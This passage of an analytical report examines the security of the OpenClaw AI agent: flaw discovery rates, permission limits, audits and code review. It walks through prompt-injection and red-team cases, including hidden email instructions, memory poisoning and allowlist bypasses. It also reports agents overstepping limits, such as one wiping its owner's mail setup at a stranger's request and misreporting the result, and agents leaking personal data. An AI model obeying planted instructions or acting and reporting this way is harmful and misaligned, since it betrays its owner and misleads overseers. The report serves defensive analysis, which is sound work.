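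They can't show the opposite either, because both the search effort and the code changed. If twice as many people were looking in May as in February, a steady discovery rate would mean that half the flaws were gone. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) used a decade of vulnerability data and found that discovery rates depend much more on factors outside a program than on its quality. OpenClaw's code also changes every day, and some changes add new flaws.

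Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for detecting flaws based on 229 OpenClaw advisories, then tested them on 217 later ones. The rules' performance on the two sets differed by less than four percentage points, so the later flaws closely resembled the earlier ones. Some may have been old mistakes that the maintainers missed while fixing similar ones, as happened with ClawJacked. Standard rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two of the scanners that OpenClaw uses, detected only 22% and 14% of the later flaws. The custom rules detected 67% and 75%, but they also raised many false alarms on current code.

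Research on older software gives little reason to expect a quick decline in the rate at which flaws are found. Rescorla could not rule out that discovery rates stay constant for years, which the technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) summarized as little or no depletion of the bug supply. *Software Security Economics* likewise found no evidence of falling fix rates in three projects, including the Apache web server. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, did find a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. Even so, over the seven and a half years they studied, the flaws present at the start had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD was also a favorable case because at least 61% of its code did not change in that time.

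AI may speed this up. A reader's comment under Stenberg's April post quotes Mozilla, which makes Firefox, as saying that defects are finite and that developers can now find them all. Another commenter, from the HAProxy project, thought the many bugs now being found were largely a backlog, some of them more than ten years old. They may be right about code that changes slowly. But curl's 22 vulnerabilities in a single release suggest that even such code has a long backlog, and that each better tool finds flaws that earlier ones missed.

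AI scanners make it possible to keep search effort constant, which Ozment and Schechter could not do because vulnerability reports don't record how long or how skillfully anyone looked. An outside group could freeze one OpenClaw release, apply only its security fixes, and run the same model on it every month with the same amount of computing. If the scanner found 40 confirmed flaws in the first month, 20 in the second and 10 in the third, about 10 of the kind it can detect would remain. The group would have to scan each new release the same way to learn whether new code was adding flaws faster than the maintainers removed them. It would also have to repeat the whole process whenever a much better model appeared.

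## The case for limiting what the agent can reach

Nobody knows how many flaws remain in OpenClaw, but supporters of limited access think users can protect themselves without knowing. Even an agent with no bugs would pass strangers' emails to a model that might obey instructions in them. Supporters therefore argue that users should assume someone will eventually mislead the agent, and should limit what it can reach. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* also advises users to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and to decide first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act.

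A model that rarely obeys malicious text is still a risk, because an attacker can send as many emails as he likes. If each one succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^n. An attacker who sends a hundred emails has a 63% chance of success against a model that resists 99% of them, and about a 10% chance against one that resists 99.9%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so it overstates the risk if he keeps sending the same text and understates it if he learns from his failures.

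*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests agents systematically. It uses a model to generate attack scenarios, turns some of them into a fixed benchmark, and runs the benchmark on seven agents with four models from different companies. The agents include OpenClaw, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and three designed with security in mind. The paper concludes that its attacks work even against the most advanced of these systems. A benchmark designed to expose weaknesses can show that they exist, but it doesn't measure how likely a user is to face a hijacking in an ordinary month.

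### One hijacked mailbox, three permissions

Suppose the freelancer's agent reads the email with the white text, and the model obeys the instruction to forward the last ten invoices. The damage depends on what the mail token permits:

| Mailbox access | What the attacker can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Receive the invoices, obtain password-reset links, write to customers as the freelancer, delete the evidence | Second login factors on the other accounts |
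| Read-only | Receive anything in the mailbox, if the agent has another way to send it out | The mail provider, which refuses to send or delete |
| Read, and write drafts | The same, and plant false details in a draft | The freelancer, who checks each draft before sending it |

Read-only access blocks the forwarding, but an agent that can also open web pages could send the attacker an invoice by putting its text in a web address on the attacker's site and visiting it. A command line offers many more ways to send data out. So read-only access keeps the invoices private only if the agent's other tools can't send data to the attacker.

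If the agent can only save drafts, it writes the payment reminder and the freelancer sends it. The attacker can no longer write to customers directly, but he could get the agent to put his own bank account number in the reminder. The freelancer might notice this when checking one draft a day, but when checking 30 will probably look at the names and amounts and miss the account number. If the mail provider's permission to write drafts also covers sending, a separate program has to hold the token and let the agent do nothing but save drafts.

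Some attacks don't require the agent to send anything. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a run in which a real OpenClaw agent, using GPT-5.4, received four unread emails on a test server. The attacker had disguised one as a routine note from the owner to himself. When the user asked for a summary over Discord, the agent wrote the attacker's text into its permanent profile of the user and left that email out of the summary. The chat showed no sign of the change. We can't tell from one run how often this works. Read-only mail access would not have prevented it, because the attack changed the agent's own memory. A false memory could influence the agent weeks later, perhaps after the user has given it wider permissions.

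### What each limit leaves open

The simplest limit is to give the agent its own accounts. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends this for companies that share an agent, along with a dedicated machine and browser profile. It also warns against signing the agent in to personal Apple, Google or password-manager accounts. The freelancer could create a mailbox for the agent and forward only messages from known customers to it. Password-reset links and most emails from strangers would then never reach the agent. However, the forwarding rule would let through emails from a criminal who had taken over a customer's mailbox. Separate accounts also help much less if the agent runs on the freelancer's everyday laptop, where it may find the credentials for the freelancer's existing accounts.

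Narrow permissions limit what a thief or a misled agent can do with a token, and a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old backup. But an agent that works all day needs new access tokens, so it often also holds a refresh token that it exchanges for them. OpenClaw's database contains both kinds for some connected services. A thief who copies the refresh token can usually keep getting access until someone revokes it. Expiry also does little against prompt injection, since the misled agent acts while its token is valid. Auth0, which sells access-management software, argues in *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* that delegated permissions would protect users from key-stealing skills better than encrypting the keys would.

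A credential broker lets the agent use a secret without exposing it to the model. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes the project's version. The user saves a key, such as the one for the payment service, and names the exact web hosts that may receive it. When the agent runs a command, the command gets an encrypted placeholder instead of the key. The request then passes through a small program on the same machine, which replaces the placeholder with the real key if the destination is on the list and refuses the request if it is not. An attacker who persuades the agent to post its key on his website gets at most a useless placeholder.

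The broker can't check whether the user wanted a particular request, even when it goes to the right host. A misled agent could still refund a customer who had asked for nothing, and a service that repeats the key in its reply would reveal it to the agent. Ordinary sandboxed commands don't receive the placeholders, so the user generally has to choose between the broker and the sandbox for each command. In September, a command lost its access to the broker when the agent finished the task, but by late October OpenClaw let a background command keep its access until it exited or someone stopped it.

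High-impact actions, such as payments, should require a person's approval. The software has to enforce this, because misleading input could cause the model to skip this step. OpenClaw ties each approval to a specific command, but its developers acknowledge that they don't track every way a command can load further code. The person also has to be able to see what they are approving, and a 240-character limit in the Mac app once prevented that. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row may well approve the next one without reading it.

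According to OpenClaw's documentation, its sandbox has three settings: off, on for every session, or on for every session except the main chat. Sandboxed commands run in isolation, and by default they have either no network access or only the access that a policy permits. These limits make it much harder for a hijacked agent to copy the freelancer's other files and send them elsewhere. But plugins run inside the gateway, outside the sandbox, so a mail plugin with permission to send could still forward the invoices.

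### One trusted person per agent

The maintainers use their written trust model to decide which of these failures to treat as vulnerabilities. In May, OpenClaw's guidance was still written for a single user, but the current version also allows a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who can message the agent effectively shares its permissions. If the freelancer's agent can issue refunds and customers can chat with it, a customer may be able to get a refund just by asking.

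By default, any agent outside a sandbox can read the conversations of the other agents on its gateway, so people who don't trust one another need separate gateways, not just separate agents. Auth0 likewise recommends a separate bot for shared workspaces, with different credentials and no access to personal files or memory.

This rule works reasonably well for chat apps, where OpenClaw can require unknown senders to complete a pairing step before the agent processes their messages. It works badly for a mailbox because anyone who knows the email address can send the model text, even though the freelancer may be the only person who gives the agent instructions.

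The maintainers close reports of prompt injection as requiring no action unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or the sandbox. This is reasonable because no patch to OpenClaw can make another company's model immune, and such reports could easily bury the ones the maintainers can fix. But the white-text email would not count as a vulnerability under this rule if the agent had permission to forward the invoices. The number of published advisories is therefore a very poor measure of the risk that most worries supporters of limited access.

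### Twenty researchers against six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when strangers can talk to an agent. The study set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts, long-term memory and access to Discord. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, 20 AI researchers tried to break the agents, for example by impersonating people, inventing emergencies or planting instructions in files. The paper presents 11 case studies, most of them failures, and also describes some attacks that the agents resisted, such as a request to help forge an email. The study aimed to establish that serious failures could happen and did not estimate how often they would.

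In one case, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email that revealed it. Ash had no tool for deleting individual emails, so it wiped its local mail setup, after asking the researcher instead of its owner for confirmation. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server. Another researcher claimed to be short of time and got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, followed by the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

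In a third test, the researchers planted personal data in a mailbox managed by an agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when a researcher asked for the emails themselves, it returned them with the number and a bank account number still in the text.

Steinberger objected to the paper in his spring post on OpenClaw's blog, writing that the researchers had given the agents sudo (administrator) rights and broad command-line access, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. He said they later added a short acknowledgment that they had disabled the guardrails.

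The February text of the paper supports some of this. Shapira and colleagues write that their agents had an unrestricted command line, no limits on their tools and, in some cases, sudo rights. But they list these as their own choices, separate from OpenClaw's defaults, and say they did not mean to criticize an unfinished product. The virtual machines were a sandbox of sorts, because they protected the researchers' own computers. In an ordinary installation on a personal machine, the paper notes, the agent can by default reach all the owner's files and credentials. So the setup was looser than normal in some ways and stricter in others.

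His objection explains some failures better than others. Ash probably couldn't have wiped its mail setup without the command line. But Jarvis could reveal the number just by reading a mailbox and replying in a chat, so removing sudo or adding a sandbox would not have kept it private. Steinberger's stronger point is that OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent. In all of these cases, someone other than the owner was trying to misuse the agent, and OpenClaw's trust model doesn't support sharing an agent with people who might do that. A freelancer who lets nobody else chat with the agent is less exposed to these particular attacks. Even so, a model that withholds a number and then discloses the email containing it can't be relied on to protect a mailbox. Steinberger recommends that groups separate their agents and credentials and turn on sandboxing, which is close to what supporters of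 limited access would advise.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 turns on

OpenClaw 2.0, also numbered 2026.8.1, came out at the end of August after nearly seven weeks without a release. It added several of the limits described above. TechSpot lists masked prompts that keep credentials out of the chat, file access restricted to a workspace, and one-time approvals that expire when an automation's behavior changes. The installer also blocks network installations that would expose OpenClaw without a login, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. But many of the strongest protections are optional:

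| Protection | Default setting | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | 22 November 2026 |
| Approval of commands | Off | 22 November 2026 |
| Credential broker | Off | 25 October 2026 |
| Encryption of the secret store | None | 10 September 2026 |

Press reports that 2.0 shipped with the sandbox off were therefore correct, and later releases had not changed this by late November. The sandbox was not new, though, and documentation shipped with a June version already described it as off by default. OpenClaw's developers write in their explanation of its architecture that anyone who wants a hardened setup must configure it deliberately.

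The reports about the secret store were also correct. According to the documentation in September, OpenClaw kept secrets unencrypted in a database file that only the account running the gateway could open. It is unclear whether a later release has changed that. Earlier versions had the same weakness, as the Cloud Security Alliance also found. Encrypting the store would mainly protect secrets on a stolen disk or in a stray backup, and full-disk encryption, which OpenClaw recommends, already covers the stolen disk. Encrypting the store would help less against malware on a running computer, because the gateway has to be able to decrypt the secrets to use them.

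The missing encryption is more serious when the sandbox is off. The broker hides a key from the model, but an agent that runs commands directly on the computer normally has the same rights as the gateway and can open the file containing the key. OpenClaw's *Secrets* acknowledges that the store does not stop such an agent from reading files, and leaves that to the sandbox. Turning on the broker alone therefore protects a user against a careless leak but not against an agent instructed to look for the key.

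The maintainers defend running commands without approval as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. They had also seen stricter settings cause problems, since some of the earlier fixes removed features for people running OpenClaw on one computer, though Steinberger doesn't say how many of them complained. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that after 2.0, users complained about broken gateways, lost automations and model logins that had stopped working. Those problems are an understandable reason not to turn on a sandbox for everyone at once. The project could still turn it on by default for new users who connect a mailbox or a payment account, since they have the most to lose and no existing setup to break.

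### Limits that need review, and work the agent can no longer do

Many of these limits are also code that someone has to check. The January link flaw let an attacker turn off approvals and the sandbox. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* covers the later "Claw Chain" flaws, some of them in a sandbox component. A broker is a particularly attractive target because it handles every key the user has given it.

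This objection has less force against limits that someone else enforces. If the mail provider doesn't allow a token to send messages, no bug in OpenClaw can override that. The security policy of Hermes Agent, a rival open-source agent, goes further and states that only the operating system is a security boundary against a hostile model. Users should therefore rely first on limits set by the mail provider, the payment service or a separate computer, and treat OpenClaw's own settings as a second layer. Those settings still need an independent review, but a flaw in them would expose less.

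Limited access also makes the agent less useful. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher who spoke to Fortune (2026), called this the fundamental tension in such systems, because wider access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous. The loss varies a great deal between tasks. OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 describes an agent that watches for emails from a school and messages the parent on Telegram about homework. That agent needs only the school's emails, which a forwarding rule can supply, and permission to message one person. The announcement's other example is an agent that searches old receipts to find which iPad someone bought, then sends the answer to his brother. That agent needs the whole mailbox and permission to write to other people.

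TechSpot's description of the remaining users suggests many wouldn't lose much. They mostly use OpenClaw for jobs such as watching an inbox, scanning a network on a schedule or comparing flights. The freelancer would lose more, because the agent could no longer handle billing unattended, though it could still draft reminders from customers' forwarded emails and a read-only list of unpaid invoices.

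Some developers have tried to solve the review problem by writing much smaller agents. NanoClaw's developers promote it as small enough for a user to read in full, and TechSpot mentions two other lightweight alternatives, zeroclaw and goclaw. In a short program, a competent reader can trace where each secret goes, which would have exposed the January link flaw. But most users can't read code that well, and even a small agent relies on outside libraries and has to be read again after it changes. Its model may also follow the white text as readily as a larger agent's would, so the freelancer would still be wise to give it a separate mailbox.

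## Do independent audits find what public reports miss?

An audit is supposed to cover the parts of OpenClaw that people reporting flaws haven't chosen to examine. Early in 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers promised a review of the whole codebase, and by September the security firm Trail of Bits had completed an audit. The project had published more than 600 advisories by then, and Trail of Bits still found 24 vulnerabilities.

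### A plan with weeks but no dates

Jamieson O'Reilly, who led the plan, had publicized problems in OpenClaw as an outside researcher before he joined the project. He had joined by mid-February 2026, when OpenClaw's security policy for version 2026.2.15 named him. At about the same time, the blogger jcmunera called his arrival the most important change in a 16-day period that also brought more than 40 fixes. According to the policy, the project had no bug bounty and no budget for paid reports.

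The plan had four phases over 12 weeks. It covered the core program, the phone and desktop apps, ClawHub, the build and release process, and the maintainers' procedures. If week one fell in mid-February, the code review should have ended around mid-May.

| Phase | What the maintainers promised | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An open description of the risks, which anyone could add to | A threat model based on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, with a guide for contributors |
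| Roadmap | Defensive goals, tracked in public | A blog post in May that separated finished work from work in progress and research |
| Code review | A manual review of all the code, repairs and a summary of findings | No post about the results on OpenClaw's blog |
| Triage | A process for handling reports, with deadlines | The process and the deadlines |

The missing code review results matter most, because only that phase required someone to read the parts of the program that no reporter had chosen to examine. The Trail of Bits audit may have replaced the review, but its results came out about four months after the planned end. The original review would have been less independent, because O'Reilly would have been checking some design decisions he had helped make.

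For a critical flaw, such as one that lets a stranger run commands or skip the login, OpenClaw promises a first reply within 24 hours and aims for a fix within 7 days. It aims to fix high-severity flaws within 30 days and medium ones within 90, and sets no date for low-severity ones. The maintainers fixed ClawJacked well within the 30-day target, but that report was well documented and came from a company. The security page gives no figures on how often they meet the targets.

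Reports that don't suggest a fix get lower priority. This filters out people who forward a scanner's output without understanding it, but it also delays reports from anyone who can prove a flaw exists but doesn't know how to fix it.

Auditors routinely check a project's claims against its program, and OpenClaw's security page would have benefited from that check. According to the page in May, OpenClaw blocked any command not on an approved list until the user allowed it. By November, the documentation listed command approval as off by default. The maintainers may have changed the default in between, but a user who still relied on the May page would expect more protection than the program gives.

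### Twenty-four flaws, none of them critical

The audit came through Patch the Planet, an initiative OpenAI announced on 22 June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, each engagement starts with a conversation with the maintainers, and security engineers check findings before passing them on. The engineers also help write patches and tests.

An AI model does much of the searching. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the first week, the firm's engineers worked on 19 projects, including curl and Python, and sent them 64 pull requests. The model took old vulnerabilities and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. It also compared programs that are supposed to behave identically, since any difference means that at least one of them is probably wrong. For one heavily reviewed library, it built a system in less than a day that feeds a program malformed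 input until something breaks. The firm estimated that this would have taken one of its specialists two or three weeks.

According to ClawBeat, the engineers searched OpenClaw for vulnerabilities with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and then reviewed the findings themselves. They confirmed 2 high-severity, 16 medium-severity and 6 low-severity vulnerabilities. The maintainers included the fixes in version 2026.8.1 and the extended-stable version 2026.7.33. Version 2026.8.1 came out at the end of August, which gave users about three weeks to update before ClawBeat published its summary.

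ClawBeat's page is an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's own recap. OpenClaw's blog lists the recap and confirms that Trail of Bits carried out a "broad" audit through OpenAI's initiative, but the severity figures and the causes come from ClawBeat. ClawBeat's page doesn't include which version the engineers examined, how long they spent or what they left out. Readers can't tell whether a part of OpenClaw with no findings passed the audit or wasn't in it, which is the same problem public reports have.

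Twenty-four flaws is a small number for OpenClaw, which was publishing that many advisories every five or six days in early May. The flaws also look milder than earlier ones. Only 2 of the 24 were high-severity, whereas Suwansathit and colleagues counted 54 critical or high advisories among the 121 about the gateway's connections.

The audit results fit three explanations. Public reporters may already have found most of the worst flaws, which would support the case for open repair. Security companies have a reason to look for flaws that make headlines, while auditors record the dull ones too. The two groups may also grade severity differently.

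Trail of Bits did not write OpenClaw's code, so it was independent in the ordinary sense. The audit's sponsor was less independent. Steinberger works at OpenAI, where he runs the Claw Labs team, and OpenAI also supplies OpenClaw with computing and a security scanner. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported early talks about OpenAI buying Trail of Bits. The audit was already finished, and there is no sign that anyone softened the findings. Skeptics would find a second audit harder to accept if OpenAI owned the firm that did it.

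The maintainers' threat model probably made the audit faster. Trail of Bits found that AI models tend to rate every bug as critical unless they have a project's own threat model and severity rules. On one Python project, these documents greatly reduced false alarms. But auditors who use them may also adopt the maintainers' exclusions, such as the exclusion of prompt injection.

### Four mistakes that kept coming back

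ClawBeat lists the causes that recurred in the findings without describing the individual flaws. It uses made-up cases and older public reports to show how each cause works.

Permissions can get lost when an agent splits a job into steps. Suppose the freelancer lets a bookkeeper use the agent, but only to read invoices. The bookkeeper asks for a yearly total, and the agent starts a helper agent to add up the figures. If the program passes on the task without the restriction, the helper can also issue refunds. A reviewer could read the code for each step and find nothing wrong, because the restriction is lost between steps. In OpenClaw's spring post, Steinberger listed a similar bug as fixed, in which a connection could have wider permissions after reconnecting than before.

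Another cause was that the program had several names for one thing. The freelancer might forbid the agent to use a tool called "payments" while a plugin offers the same tool as "billing". If the program compares only names, the agent can still use the tool as "billing". GitLab's database lists a related flaw in OpenClaw's Telegram connection, which could recognize approved senders by username instead of by their permanent ID number. If an approved customer gave up her username, a stranger could claim it and start giving the agent orders.

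Sometimes the program checked one thing and then acted on another. OpenClaw's roadmap post from May explains how this happens with web pages. Before fetching a page, a program looks up the site's numerical address to check that it is public, then looks it up again to connect. An attacker who controls the site can change the answer between the two lookups, so the program approves a public address but connects to a private machine. OpenClaw's developers responded by sending web traffic through a proxy that can check the address at the moment of connection, though they acknowledge that some traffic can still bypass it.

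Approvals had a similar problem. NixOS, a Linux project that tracks vulnerabilities in the software it packages, lists a flaw caused by differences between the settings on the gateway and on the device that ran the command. An attacker could use the mismatch to do more than the user had approved. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.6.5.

The last cause was access that continued after it had been revoked. If the freelancer dismisses the bookkeeper at noon, a task the bookkeeper started at eleven may keep running with his old permissions until it ends. To prevent this, the program has to check permissions again while the task runs. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a brief case, in which a token for the chat service Mattermost still worked for a time after someone had revoked it. A longer-lasting case became public on 26 September, five days after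 ClawBeat's summary. According to stack.watch's *Openclaw Openclaw*, the person who first published an organization's skill on ClawHub could still transfer or delete it after losing their rights in that organization.

All these public cases except the ClawHub flaw predate the audit's results, so public reporters had already found each kind of mistake, or a similar one, and Trail of Bits found more instances. As with ClawJacked, the maintainers had usually fixed only the place that a report described.

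They had noticed this themselves, and by May they had written 148 rules for a code scanner, each based on an earlier advisory, report or review finding. They ran the rules on every proposed change, which should stop an old bug from returning in the same form. The rules work less well for a lost permission, because a scanner that looks for suspicious code has trouble detecting a restriction that nobody wrote.

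Endor Labs, which found seven flaws in OpenClaw in February, similarly said that vulnerabilities in agents often span several files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. It also said that scanners designed for ordinary web programs can't follow data from the model to a tool. The company sells code analysis, so it has a commercial interest in these claims, but the January link flaw fits its description.

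### Which public finds would a single audit have made?

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted OpenClaw's advisories by the part of the program they concerned, first in February and again in April:

| Part of OpenClaw | February 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 40 | 121 |
| Connections to chat apps | 35 | 119 |
| Rules for allowing commands | 46 | 77 |
| Carrying out the model's tool choices | 40 | 69 |
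| Sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Material the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Host computer, model provider and links between agents | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **190** | **470** |

Many of the chat-app flaws had the same cause. OpenClaw supported 15 chat services, and the code for each had its own check on who could give the agent orders, often based on a name the sender could change. Public reporters found these flaws one at a time. An auditor who found this mistake in two or three of the services would probably have recommended a single shared check for all 15.

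The rules for allowing commands also shared a weakness, because OpenClaw tried to judge what a command would do by reading its text. People got around the rules by splitting a command over two lines, abbreviating an option or calling the command through a program that contains many others. An audit wouldn't have found every such trick, but its most useful finding would have been that the method was unsound.

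Together, these two parts account for 196 advisories, or 42% of the total. One competent audit in February would probably have identified the causes of a large share of them, even if it had listed only a few dozen individual flaws.

There were no advisories about the host computer, the model provider or the links between agents in February, but there were six by mid-April. With an audit that had a written scope, users would have known in February whether anyone had examined those parts, which is an advantage even when the auditors find nothing.

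The 15 flaws that AISLE found are the easiest to judge, because an audit with similar tools would probably have found most of them. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the first 73 advisories, which include those 15, as a coordinated audit, but AISLE presents its share as work it did on its own initiative. AISLE's method was close to that of an audit, but users got advisories and fixes without a statement of which parts were now safe to rely on.

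Cyera, a data security company, found four flaws, known as Claw Chain, that attackers could combine to steal data, gain wider permissions and leave a way back in. The maintainers fixed them in version 2026.4.22. People who report single bugs tend to miss such combinations, and maintainers who rate each bug separately may underestimate them. Suwansathit and colleagues combined flaws from three published advisories, none rated critical on its own, into an attack that starts with one tool call and lets an attacker run programs on the user's computer without logging in.

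An auditor responsible for the whole system is more likely to look for such routes. But Suwansathit's team found theirs by reading public advisories, so this kind of analysis doesn't require a contract with the project. Timing also matters. If O'Reilly's review had kept to its schedule, it would have ended about three weeks after the Claw Chain fix.

### Two closed products with the same weaknesses

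*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that an IBM team attacked two proprietary agents in 2025 to test their defenses and found weaknesses similar to those in open-source agents. Users who choose a commercial agent because they assume a company has reviewed it properly may therefore face similar risks.

One product used an agent to help programmers fix bugs. When a developer put a special tag on a bug report, the agent read the report, diagnosed the problem and could propose new code. Anyone could write a bug report, and the agent read its raw text, while the developer saw only the formatted page. The testers hid instructions in a link with no visible text, so a developer could see nothing odd in the report and tag it, and the agent might then follow the instructions.

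The agent could run only commands from an approved list, and its developers had banned some dangerous options. They had blocked one option that makes a file-search program run other programs but missed another that does nearly the same. The testers used such gaps to take control of the container the agent ran in. From there they could reach cloud storage holding copies of other repositories connected to the service. OpenClaw's rules for allowing commands failed for much the same reason.

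The developers told the testers that a user who tags a report consents to anything the agent then does. This defense is weak when the user can't see the instructions. The developers had also relied on cloud security designed for ordinary applications, whose users can't get the software to write and run new code.

The other product let users build their own chatbots. It ran their Python code on the company's servers with few restrictions, because the developers expected users to add safeguards before deploying a chatbot. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the server, the model's reply included a warning that the code might be unsafe, but the model still wrote and ran it. The testers could also run code through a debugging page without using the model. On the server, they found internal certificates and data left over from earlier sessions, which could have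 exposed one user's files to another.

IBM's team studied only two closed products and didn't choose them at random, so the results can't show that closed agents are as flawed as open ones on average. The products' developers also had different aims from OpenClaw's. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a company's private review as equivalent to an independent one. The paper doesn't name the products, so their users can't look up whether they were affected, while OpenClaw's users can at least read its advisories.

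### How much an audit leaves behind

Even a good audit misses vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* quotes the maintainer of another open-source project, which had been audited the year before and had since received many AI-generated reports. Patch the Planet found nine more vulnerabilities there in four days. The firm chose the quotation to advertise its work, but it also suggests how much the earlier audit missed, unless the flaws were introduced after it.

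Trail of Bits has the same problem with its own audits. In 2025, attackers took $129 million from Balancer and $8 million from Bunni, two cryptocurrency projects the firm had audited, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*. Protos doesn't say whether the attackers used code that the firm had examined. OpenClaw's audit is also becoming outdated because the maintainers change the code every day.

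Once flaws are found, maintainers still have to fix them. On 25 October, Patch the Planet had 1,995 findings in 68 projects, and 1,316 of those findings still had no patch, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). OpenClaw's maintainers did much better, having fixed every finding they considered actionable by the time they published. Patches can also introduce new faults. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 of its accepted changes and found that they had introduced 21, mostly features that no longer worked properly. None weakened a security protection, according to the firm. Somebody should check OpenClaw's patches for new faults too, preferably someone who didn't write them.

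The audit's 24 findings prove that public reporters had missed something, but they don't reveal how much. The number of flaws that both groups find independently would be more informative. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. For software, the estimate is

N ≈ P × A / B

where P is the number of flaws that public reporters found in one release, A is the number that auditors found in the same release, and B is the number that both found.

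Suppose public reporters found 300 flaws in an old OpenClaw release, and auditors who hadn't seen those reports found 60, including 40 of the same ones. The public found two-thirds of the flaws the auditors found, so it probably found about two-thirds of all the flaws, or 300 out of 450. The two groups together found 320, which leaves about 130. The true number would probably be higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance.

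The Trail of Bits results can't be used this way, because the maintainers had already fixed the flaws that the public had reported. A proper test would need an old release and an AI model trained before that release's advisories were published, because a later model might reproduce them from its training data. OpenClaw could also run a rougher test with its existing records by counting how many of the 24 flaws someone else reported while Trail of Bits' findings were still private.

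## Can a small team review the code it is sent?

Between audits, OpenClaw's maintainers have to catch any problems in new changes. The project gets about 290 commits a day. If each took ten minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 48 hours of work a day, or nearly 340 hours over a seven-day week. That is full-time work for more than eight people.

OpenClaw named six engineers when it announced its foundation in July 2026. A copy of its contributing rules from the spring lists 23 maintainers, including two of those six, so about 27 people could share the review work if nobody has left. If the six engineers did nothing but review, they could supply 240 hours in a 40-hour week. The other 21 people, most of whom have day jobs, would each have to add almost five hours to cover the rest.

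The total depends heavily on how long a review takes and how many commits need one:

| Time per commit | Commits that need a reviewer | Hours a week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | All | 338 | 8.5 |
| 10 minutes | Half | 169 | 4.2 |
| 30 minutes | All | 1,015 | 25 |
| 30 minutes | Half | 508 | 13 |

The commit count is an imprecise measure of how many pull requests the maintainers review. They usually squash an accepted pull request into one commit, but many other commits are their own work, and some only correct documentation. The count also leaves out rejected pull requests, which somebody still has to look at. A change to the login code needs far more than ten minutes of review, though that is plenty for a spelling correction.

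The maintainers' own commits also need review by a second person. In a blog post quoted in *Read the code* (2026), Steinberger wrote that he watches AI-written code go by and sometimes looks at key parts, but "most code I don't read". If he worked on OpenClaw the same way, much of its early code probably reached users before anyone had read it line by line.

### Pull requests as problem descriptions

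By late April 2026, OpenClaw had more than 1,800 contributors, according to Li and colleagues. Some opened hundreds of pull requests at once, using what the maintainer Josh Lehman described to GitHub as automated software factories, which searched the project for issues. This is much less common in most projects. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers of the median project had flagged 4.5 pull requests as AI slop, although one project had 454.

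OpenClaw's maintainers adapted by treating each pull request as a description of a problem, even if they might throw away its code. Steinberger calls these pull requests "prompt requests". OpenClaw's guide for new maintainers advises them to find all the pull requests about the same problem, merge the best one and close the rest, which often settles five or more at once. Under OpenClaw's *PR Operations*, scripts suggest the next group of pull requests, and a maintainer claims it for a limited time so that two people don't do the same work.

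Rewriting a stranger's code makes it harder for a hostile contributor to get a specific line into the program, but someone else should then check the new code. The rule against merging one's own work without review doesn't guarantee this, because the guide lets one maintainer review, rewrite and merge someone else's pull request. If the maintainer replaces most of the code, perhaps only that person and an AI reviewer will have looked at the result.

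Bots do the first screening. OpenClaw's *Pull request review flow* describes Barnacle, which follows fixed rules and can label or close a pull request that has no evidence, mixes in unrelated work or comes from someone who already has more than 20 open. ClawSweeper uses an AI model to review what remains. On 1 May, OpenClaw's ClawSweeper dashboard listed 7,685 open items across three repositories, and the bot had reviewed 7,634 of them within seven days. A person spending ten minutes on each would have needed about 32 working weeks.

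The project treats a positive result from ClawSweeper as evidence, not approval. OpenClaw's *Maintainer Handbook* calls the bot and the automated tests "backstops, not brains". It also asks maintainers to talk to each other before changing the main list of dependencies, the setup process for new users, or more than about 30 files.

The maintainers also ask contributors for screenshots, test results and, if possible, their conversation with the coding agent, and want them to confirm that they understand the code. Steinberger says nobody cares who wrote the code as long as the contributor thought about the feature. But according to his colleague Vincent Koc, a good proportion of the first-time contributors whose work got merged were not developers. Their screenshots can prove that a feature works, but their assurance that the code is sound is weak evidence.

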